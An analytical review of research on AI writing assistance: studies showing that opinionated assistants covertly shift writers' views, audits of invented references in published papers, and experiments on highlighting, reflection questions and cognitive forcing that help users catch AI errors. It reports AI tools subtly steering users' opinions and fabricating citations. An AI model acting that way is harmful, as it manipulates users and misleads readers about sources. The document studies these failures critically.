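AI tools can also change what a writer argues, and this is harder to notice than a spelling mistake because no single sentence has to be wrong. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on the early model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

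People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for social media as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of people who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media had similar effects in the other direction. Haste explains only part of these effects, because people who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards the assistant's side.

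| | Assistant agreed with the writer | Assistant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced | 10% | 30% |
| Thought it had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | About 20% |

Some of the people who denied any influence were probably right. The two groups' survey answers differed by only ten percentage points, so many people may have held the opinion they would have held anyway. The low figures for noticing the slant are better evidence of misjudgment, because every assistant in the experiment was slanted.

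*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 people. In the first, an assistant suggested arguments for standardised testing in education. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who used it ended up almost half a point more favourable to testing than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments in a list had a smaller effect.

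About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, and the shift in opinion occurred among them too. They could keep the assistant's words out of their essays, but they could not fully control its effect on what they thought.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance. People then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and again moved towards the assistant's view. Telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the assistants' users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

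A warning may fail because a writer who knows to look for bias still has to find it in a sentence that sounds sensible. The researchers measured only short-term effects. Warnings might work better for factual mistakes, which people can check.

### Why approving edits can feel like control

When a writer approves an AI-written text, she makes a decision and takes responsibility for the result. Both can make her feel in control, even if she would have approved a worse text just as readily.

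In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph from the person's numerical rating of the proposal, their notes or their full text. The researchers told participants to edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly very lightly, and preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

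Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. When they read the AI paragraphs, they judged the writers' political opinions to be about four points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers to be eight points more confident. These comparisons included the writers' edits and left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own. Yet most writers had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme.

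Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the AI paragraphs made those impressions less accurate. Yet in about half of the cases in which writers preferred the AI paragraph, one reason they gave was that it expressed their real views better than their own prose did.

In a follow-up with 669 writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no clear effect on how often they edited or which paragraph they preferred. The researchers conclude that ignorance of this tendency is unlikely to explain the writers' choices, and that writers may accept some distortion in return for clearer writing. It is also possible that writers believed the notice but could not see the exaggeration in the paragraph they were reading, since an average shift of four points is small. The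 experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Polished text may also discourage editing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers who edited scientific abstracts without knowing their source felt less need to change the AI-written ones. They were also more confident in their edits to those abstracts.

The reasons people give for approving a text are not good evidence of control either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. They could not see the two answers side by side on that page and had little at stake, so people may do better with their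 own writing. Still, a writer who can explain why she approved an edit may have thought of the explanation afterwards.

Researchers could test whether approval amounts to control by mixing harmful edits with good ones and checking whether people reject the harmful ones more often. Suppose a tool proposes 40 edits to the psychologist's draft, and ten of them introduce errors. She considers each one and rejects four, three of which were good. She has rejected 10% of the good edits and 10% of the harmful ones, so her d′ is zero, no better than if she had rejected edits at random.

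Researchers should also compare the finished text with the text that accepting every edit would produce. In this example, accepting every edit would leave ten new errors in the draft, and her forty decisions still leave nine. Researchers therefore need to know which edits were harmful and which of those the writer stopped, not only how many edits she approved and rejected. For opinions and emphasis, which have no answer key, writers could record what they mean to say before they see the AI text, and readers could then judge which version comes closer. Practice at approving edits may not help much, since the students in Fan and Chang's experiment who accepted or rejected changes one by one became no better at finding errors.

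## Invented references in published work

Participants in most experiments on error checking lose little if they miss a mistake. Authors put their names to what they publish, so their reference lists are a useful test of checking outside the laboratory. Looking up a title usually takes a minute or two. Authors are also responsible for checking. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, for example, holds them responsible for whatever an AI tool writes for them and rejects papers with invented references. If an invented reference is published, either nobody checked it or the check failed.

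Invented references appear even when authors have a lot to lose. The chairs of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, used software to check the final versions of accepted papers and had experts review every reference it flagged. They found more than 100 papers that cited works that do not exist, and withdrew the acceptances even though some authors may already have made travel plans.

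### How many there are

Yin made the largest estimate by searching for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science, law and humanities) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). Software found 95.1% of the titles in two large databases. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works. A second search, using more accurately extracted titles, left 1.54% unmatched. Yin looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

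An unmatched title may still belong to a real but obscure work. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so Yin treats that earlier level as ordinary error and counts only the excess as hallucination. This method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones.

By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were invented, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, perhaps because AI tools had started to search the web and compile references. The total of 146,932 for 2025 is based on the assumption that the trend continued for the last four months of the year.

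Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

Estimates of invented references in the same literature can differ enormously. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit by Topaz and colleagues in The Lancet, which found 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to February 2026. Yin estimates about twice as many for August 2025 alone. Topaz and colleagues verified only references with an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), so their count may miss invented references that have none. Yin's estimate could include some real, recent works that the databases had not yet listed.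 Both audits show a steep rise. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Smaller audits, in which people confirmed each case by hand, also show an increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three series of language-technology conferences and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, found no invented references in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, in 13 of 353 papers.

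Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear as AI tools improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. Published papers did not yet show a decline in early 2026. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, counted three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a large computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Papers take months to appear, so these counts may reflect the use of older tools.

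### Which authors publish them and what screening catches

Yin found the highest rates of invented references in social science and computer science, where AI-assisted writing is also common. On arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). This supports the view that AI tools caused much of the rise, though it can't show whether AI produced any particular reference.

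Less experienced authors were more likely to publish invented references. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had 62% fewer earlier publications than last authors on similar papers from the same time and field. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Newcomers know fewer of the works in their field, so they may be less likely to notice that a title is invented. Another possible explanation is that they use AI tools more. Invented references were also more common in papers by single authors and small teams than in papers by large teams.

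Some invented references name real researchers, who tend to be prominent. These researchers had 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A familiar name could make a reader less inclined to look up the title.

Screening removes only some of these references. In 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the rate of invented references reached 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts, but Yin estimates that 78.8% of all invented references passed moderation. The moderators do not audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults.

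Yin also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their later journal versions, and 85.3% of the invented references remained. Authors may have cut some of the other 14.7% to shorten the text, not because reviewers caught them. Some of the remaining references may be real works missing from the databases. Rates were markedly lower in journals in the top tenth for impact and higher in those in the bottom tenth, with no clear pattern in between.

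Lawyers have submitted invented references too. Bienz and colleagues mention a legal brief, drafted with an AI tool, that cited nonexistent court cases. Yin cites an April 2026 New York Times report in which a top law firm said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. Yin expects such errors to be more common in law and other fields that lack science's large citation databases. This is less obvious for invented cases, because opposing lawyers have good reason to look up every case cited against their client. Known incidents cannot show how often lawyers' AI tools invent cases, because they exclude those that nobody noticed or that lawyers removed before filing.

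### What researchers say about their own checking

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, combined an audit with a survey. The audit covered 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, held from 2020 to 2025. Software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references because their titles did not closely match any known work. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. They judged 739 to be invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 gave seriously wrong details for real works. The invalid references appeared in 1.07% of the papers.

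The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier rate, about 130 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference, but about 235 did. So more than half of the 2025 cases may be the kind of error authors made before AI tools were common. In one example, 16 papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, AugMix, probably because the "cite" button on a widely used conference website returns the wrong title.

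For the survey, Xu and colleagues recruited researchers through social media and by emailing 300 authors and committee members from the same eight conferences. They received 97 responses and excluded three with contradictory answers. Of the remaining 94 respondents, 75 said they used AI tools for research.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do you still verify an AI tool's reference if it looks perfect? | 65 of 75 always do |
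| Have you cited a paper that AI suggested without reading it in full? | 62 of 75 never have |
| Have you copied a reference entry from the internet without checking it? | 39 of 94 have, 26 of them "rarely" |
| Do you check the reference list when you review a paper? | 7 of 30 check carefully, 18 skim, 5 do not |
| Does peer review catch errors in reference details? | 70 of 94 say "not very effective" or "ineffective" |

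Xu and colleagues suspect that respondents exaggerated their diligence, because so many claim to verify AI references while 41.5% admit to copying entries unchecked. But both answers can be true, since someone can look up every reference that an AI tool suggests and still copy an entry from Google Scholar without checking it. A better reason for caution is that 25 of the 75 AI users said they don't use chatbots to find references, so at least 15 of the 65 people who said they "always" verify must have been describing what they would do, or what they do with references from some other AI tool.

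Few respondents seemed to rely on reviewers to catch faulty references. The question about peer review concerned wrong details, not invented works, but 86 of the 94 also said that authors are mainly responsible for checking that references are authentic. Of the 30 who answered questions about reviewing, 28 said they look for important works missing from the list, and 10 said they check whether the listed works exist.

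Six respondents ask an AI tool whether a paper exists, which can be a poor check. Xu and colleagues had 13 models from 2024 and 2025 judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers reached the models through an outside service, whose search function may have worked less well than the search in the companies' own products.

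The survey and the audit do not cover the same people. Some respondents may have written papers in the audit, but the survey was anonymous, so nobody can match their answers to their references. The overall figures do not conflict either. Ten of the 75 AI users do not always verify, and if authors in general are similar, that is more than enough to account for invalid references in 1.61% of papers, even if the other 65 users all answered truthfully.

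Xu and colleagues asked researchers what they do, but not how many invented references they thought they would catch. The survey therefore can't show whether researchers overestimate their ability to catch such references.

### False alarms in the audits

Invented references are rare, so matching errors can outnumber them even when the error rate is low. In each of the following audits, people rejected most of the software's flags.

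| Audit | Suspects | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 (29%), including real works with wrong details |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 (10%) |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 (6%) |

Some of the false alarms came from database errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the cited work. For 229 of them, the published PDF was correct and the publisher's electronic record was wrong.

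İlter (2026) withdrew an entire result for such reasons. In January 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader asked about the figures, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The corrected version, from November, found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. In the first audit, lost spaces had joined DOIs to the words that followed them, and the software had read fragments of tables as references. None of the 939 references counted as "phantoms" in that audit was fabricated. The software had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, including three that contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

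Nine of those 13 combined parts of real publications. One had the correct identifier for a well-known paper, Self-Refine, but gave invented authors and an altered title. If the psychologist clicked on a link like that, she would land on a real paper on the right topic and might well move on to the next reference.

Ready-made checking programs do not yet solve the problem. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents one that runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop. Badalova and Mayr tested this program and four others on 33 references with problems and 71 sound ones. It caught 18 of the 33 and wrongly flagged 20 of the 71. The program with the highest catch rate found 32 of the 33 but wrongly flagged 36 of the 71. Although a single reference is easy to look up, checking a whole literature still takes a great deal of human work.

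### Haste, trust or overconfidence

Suppose reference 17 in the psychologist's draft does not exist, and it appears in her published review. This could have happened in several ways:

- She read through the list, confident that she would recognise a fake, and missed it.
- She ran out of time and knew that she had not checked.
- She believed that AI tools with web search no longer invent references.
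- She did not much care whether the reference was real.
- A co-author added it after she had finished checking.
- She looked it up and found an entry for it in Google Scholar.

She clearly overestimated her ability to catch errors only in the first case. In the third, she misjudged the tool, and in the last, she made a reasonable check that happened to fail. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", and Yin reports that such entries are becoming more common as papers cite invented works. Most of Xu and colleagues' respondents get their reference details from Google Scholar's "cite" button.

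There is little evidence about which of these explanations is most common. If co-authors' late additions were the main cause, large teams should have more invented references, but they have fewer. That may be because they have more people checking or use AI tools less. ACL authors risked losing an accepted paper, so indifference is less likely in their case, unless they did not expect anyone to check the references.

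Authors' disclosures reveal little about how invented references get into papers. All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose their use of AI, but no authors disclosed using it to generate references in the 2025 papers. One paper contained a link with a tag pointing to ChatGPT, although its authors had reported using AI only for grammar. Bienz and colleagues did not ask any authors for an explanation. The authors may have concealed what they did, forgotten it, or not known what a colleague had done.

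In one of their cases, a paper cited a work that existed only as an unfinished upload on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. The upload had bullet points for paragraphs and empty figures, and someone had posted it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The date suggests that someone may have created the source to fit the reference, so this may not have been a failed check.

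The audits also cannot show how good authors are at catching invented references, because auditors find only the errors that authors missed. If an AI tool invents one reference and the author checks nothing, one invented reference remains in the paper. If the tool invents ten and the author catches nine, one also remains. The first author caught none and the second caught 90%, but an auditor would find the same thing in both papers. Users can't work out their catch rate from memory either, because they remember only the errors they caught. Fan and Chang could calculate a catch rate because they had planted the invented references themselves.

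### What researchers would have to ask authors

To test for overestimation, researchers would have to ask authors about a particular paper and then audit that paper. They could ask:

- Which references did an AI tool suggest, and who added them?
- How many of these did you look up, and how?
- How many invented references did you remove while writing?
- How many do you think are still in the paper?

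The last two answers give the catch rate an author believes she achieved. For example, an author who says she removed nine invented references and left none believes she caught them all. If her saved drafts and chat logs show that the tool supplied 12, and an audit finds three of them in the published paper, she actually caught 75%. Without the drafts, researchers could still test whether she knows how many errors remain, but they couldn't measure how many she caught.

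The researchers would also have to choose the authors before auditing their papers. If they contacted only authors whose papers contained an invented reference, everyone who answered "none are left" would be wrong, however good authors are at judging their own lists. Suppose 1,000 authors each say they are 98% sure that their list contains no invented references, and 20 of the lists turn out to contain one. The group is perfectly calibrated, but those 20 authors would look overconfident if they were the only ones studied.

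The timing of the questions would also matter. An author who has just learned that one of her references does not exist may remember being in a hurry, even if she felt confident at the time. A conference could avoid this by asking all authors when they submit their final versions, before it checks the references.

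## What helps users judge and catch errors better

A remedy can improve users' judgement of their own checking, make them check more, or help them catch more errors, and it may do one without the others. Suppose the psychologist gets an aid and catches eight of the 12 errors in her test text instead of six, but now believes that she caught all 12. Her text is better, but she still overestimates how many she caught by four. Telling her instead that she had caught six would have corrected her estimate without improving the text.

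### Highlighting doubtful passages

In 2024, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reported a field experiment by MIT and the consulting company Accenture with 140 of Accenture's research professionals. Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any source. One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things the prompt mentioned but ChatGPT left out. A third saw these marks plus purple ones on text that matched the prompt and other sources.

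| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | No clear difference | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | No clear difference | 61% |

People without highlighting also missed more errors than people with it, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These percentages are relative, so in the first summary, people without highlighting missed about 13 errors for every 10 missed by people with it. The article doesn't include the catch rates or how often people removed correct statements because they were highlighted in orange.

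The purple marks took up a lot of time and did not help people find more omissions. The blue list helped most, probably because ordinary text doesn't show what is missing. But it covered only omissions that a comparison with the prompt could reveal. If the psychologist's prompt didn't name the three largest trials on naps, a list like this would not show her that they were missing.

The highlighting came partly from people because the tool was hypothetical, but automatic highlighters now exist. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that mark hallucinated passages, a language model at least partly marked 75% of the 10,066 passages listed in the answer key. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the misses to mistakes in the answer key, so the true rate may be higher. Overgeneralisations were the most common kind of real error among the other missed passages.

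Programs that check AI answers for errors can raise many false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 automatic flags on AI answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 (47%) marked real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were mistakes by the checking program. Most of the others came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines.

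Even so, a highlighter like this could save the psychologist time. Suppose her draft makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a program flags 15 of the wrong ones and 15 sound ones. At ten minutes per source, checking the 30 flagged claims takes five hours, while checking all 100 takes almost 17. But five errors remain among the 70 unflagged claims. If she catches all 15 flagged errors and assumes the unflagged claims are sound, she will think she caught every error.

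### The survey question behind the overestimation claim

The MIT and Accenture team also concluded, from one survey question, that people may overestimate their ability to spot AI errors. Participants were asked afterwards how much they agreed that they had become "more aware of the types of errors" to watch for in their work with generative AI. The three groups gave virtually the same answers.

The team's accounts differ in how firmly they claim that users overestimate their ability to catch errors. The account in MIT Sloan Management Review says only that users "may overestimate" it. Chakraborty (2024), Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that participants "continued to overestimate" it. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline says that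 people who benefited from the highlighting were no more likely to report that it had made them more accurate, which "suggests an overconfidence bias".

The survey answers don't show that people misjudged their ability to catch errors. Those who agreed with the statement reported that their awareness had grown, but didn't claim to have found any particular number of errors. If the highlighting pointed out errors without teaching people what to look for, they were right not to report greater awareness. The groups with highlighting also performed better without rating themselves higher, which overconfidence would not predict. The experiment shows that an aid can help people catch errors better without changing how they rate their own awareness.

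### Reflection questions

Three short questions helped students reject wrong advice in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026). Ren randomly assigned 342 students at a Chinese university to three groups of 114. Everyone answered 24 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone. The other two gave a first answer, discussed the question with ChatGPT (GPT-5.4) and then gave a final answer. Before the final answer, students in one of these two groups also had to write down their own reason for an answer, say which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluency, and say what would make them reject its recommendation.

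| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Final answers right | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence (0 to 100) | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| Time per question | – | 86 seconds | 105 seconds |

ChatGPT was right about equally often in both groups (66.3% and 67.0%), so better advice does not explain the difference. Ren reports that both groups usually followed correct advice, which suggests that reflection did not just make students distrust all of ChatGPT's advice.

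However, rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. About a third of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong, and students who reflected accepted these 23 percentage points less often. If they had replaced each additional wrong answer they rejected with the right one, and followed correct advice as often as before, their accuracy would have risen by seven or eight points. It rose by only 2.7 points, so they must often have swapped one wrong answer for another or rejected some correct advice.

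Ren also asked students how strongly ChatGPT had influenced each answer, and compared this with how often their answers matched its recommendation. Reflection seemed to bring the two closer together. Agreement between them rose from 0.41 to 0.59 on an index from 0 to 1, and their correlation across individual questions rose from 0.24 to 0.51.

The index depends on figures for actual reliance that conflict with the study's other results. Ren defines reliance as the share of final answers that matched ChatGPT's and gives it as 59% for students without the reflection questions and 47% for students with them. But the students without the questions got 72.4% right while accepting 62.4% of wrong advice, which is possible only if at least 81% of their answers matched ChatGPT's. The minimum for the other group is 68%. The published figures nearly match the shares of questions on which students reportedly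 changed their answer to ChatGPT's (58.6% and 46.8%), so Ren may have used the wrong measure.

The paper also concludes that students without the reflection questions underestimated their reliance. Its method cannot show this, because it scores each student's perceived and actual reliance relative to the average for the two ChatGPT groups. Overestimates and underestimates should therefore cancel out across the two groups, but the averages Ren reports (−0.22 and −0.02) are both negative. The finding on wrong advice deserves more weight because it does not depend on these scores.

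Students may be somewhat aware of their reliance even without such questions. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.355 between how much students overrelied on a chatbot and how much they thought they had. But both studies measured awareness of the AI's influence. A student could know that she had followed ChatGPT on nearly every question without knowing how many of its errors she had accepted.

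### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer, for example by giving their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early test in which people saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers found no clear differences among these three kinds of forcing and combined their results.

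| Correct ingredient chosen | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think through a decision instead of quickly accepting the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right choices and reduced the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. People without AI still did much better than those who had AI with forcing.

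Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, this suggests that they did worse when it was right. The averages imply that with forcing, people chose the correct ingredient on roughly 67% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. This estimate is imprecise, but a user whose tool is rarely wrong could lose more right answers to forcing than she gains.

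Users also have to tolerate the extra effort. In *To Trust or to Think*, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that participants disliked the designs, and quotes another researcher's view that users usually abandon everyday tools that demand such effort. Professionals may tolerate it more when a mistake could harm someone.

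Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with an AI's suggestions. A partial explanation, meant to make people think for themselves, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but a full explanation reduced it more.

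Ren's results also suggest that committing to an answer first is not enough by itself. Both ChatGPT groups answered each question before seeing any advice, but the group without the reflection questions still accepted most of the wrong advice.

Most of these experiments used questions with a right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have studied such decisions much more than writing, where interruptions may be more disruptive. One exception is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, an AI tool showed its plan and then a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the plan contained an error that carried over into the draft.

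Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, others had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, and a third group did both. In the main analysis, none of these groups clearly gave more accurate feedback or overrelied less than people who had no such questions. The only clear difference was that people who looked for assumptions did better than those who considered changes. The paper's summary says that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is easy to misread as an improvement over having no questions.

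A second analysis, which adjusted for differences among people and tasks, contradicts the first. In it, the people who looked for assumptions were the least accurate, clearly below those without questions. It also implies that people did better on drafts with errors, whereas they did worse in the raw results. One possible explanation is that the second analysis counted wrong feedback as right and vice versa. If so, looking for assumptions may have helped, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell.

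Participants who answered both kinds of question found them more helpful than those who answered only one kind, but they were not clearly more accurate. Kamei and colleagues' participants also tended to prefer the checking aids with more information. Users' ratings may therefore be a poor way to choose between remedies.

### Warnings, lessons and feedback

Warning people that a tool makes mistakes is easy, but it does not reliably help. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, people sorted geometric shapes with advice that got worse during the experiment. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by TRR 318, the German research programme behind the study. But *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites research in which warnings helped people detect hallucinations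 without clearly making them doubt true content.

Explaining how AI tools work can also make people more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some pupils in their last year of school a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The pupils then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce this share. According to the University of Warwick's summary of the study, pupils who had read the text ignored more of the correct recommendations.

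A workshop with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. Those 76 learned how language models produce text and make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts in small groups. Two days later, all the pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

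| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest change was that pupils who had attended the workshop checked more, and were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question. When judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, they also distinguished better between answers to good prompts and answers to poor ones. It is less clear that they had become better at recognising poor prompts. They accepted fewer good prompts as well as fewer poor ones, and their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was not clearly higher (0.53, compared with 0.28).

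Pupils' self-reports changed much less. None of the six attitudes to AI measured before and after the workshop, such as trust, clearly changed. Neither these ratings nor pupils' ratings of how well they monitor their own thinking predicted their scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). A teacher who evaluated the workshop by questionnaire would have missed most of its effect. The questionnaires did not cover how well pupils think they catch a chatbot's errors, so the study can't show whether the workshop reduced overestimation.

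The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. They also excluded 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources, which is what the psychologist most needs to do.

Practice may explain why some lessons worked better than others. Fan and Chang's students also improved after practising, whereas Rismani and colleagues' participants did not improve after only watching a video about how their writing assistant worked. But these studies differ in so many other ways that only a direct comparison could confirm this.

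A list of error types may be an easier way to direct people's attention. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, more experts noticed false citation details once they had a list to consult. The list describes 20 kinds of error in seven categories, and the researchers had compiled it with three other experts using 68 questions and answers. All the experts judged answers about papers they had written, so they knew the sources unusually well. They may also have found more errors with the list partly because they were checking the answers a second time.

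Telling people how many errors they or others miss might also help. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed more silent defects after learning their first results, though they had also gained practice. In Dang and Nguyen's study, only 20% of a class found the false information in ChatGPT's answer. Two months later, the researchers sent the students a survey that told a randomly chosen group about this low success rate, and 43 students replied.

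This survey is weak evidence because its table and text contradict each other. Dang and Nguyen write that students who learned about the low rate were less confident that they could detect AI errors and more worried about them. In the table, these students are more confident (3.35 versus 1.69 on a four-point scale) and less worried. Someone may have swapped the column headings, but the group sizes are also inconsistent. The table lists 23 students who had not seen the information and 20 who had, the method description reverses these numbers, and a note under the table gives 16 and 20 for the comparison. The students also took no second test, so even a correct table could not show whether their lower confidence matched their ability better or led them to catch more errors.

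### Explanations and sources

People should check AI answers more often when checking is easier, and explanations sometimes make it easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, an explanation of a maze can show the route, so a person only has to trace it. But an explanation of why napping improves memory gives a psychologist more to read, and she still has to open the research paper to check the claim.

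Sources may be more useful than explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more, while sources helped them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Search results next to an answer, wording that reflects the tool's uncertainty, and payment for right answers have also helped in experiments, though people still accepted many errors.

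### AI help for checkers

The psychologist could also ask an AI tool to help her check the draft. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions, such as whether a factual answer was right or an AI system's plan was unsafe. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer among three people for each question.

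In one kind of help, Anthropic's model Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| Right answers | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, help from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All questions, help from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
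| Questions that Sonnet got wrong, help from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong, help from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With Sonnet's help, people did much worse on the questions that Sonnet got wrong but better on the ones it got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet alone answered about 653 correctly and 347 incorrectly. With its help, people got about 48 more of the 653 right and about 56 fewer of the 347, so the total fell by only eight.

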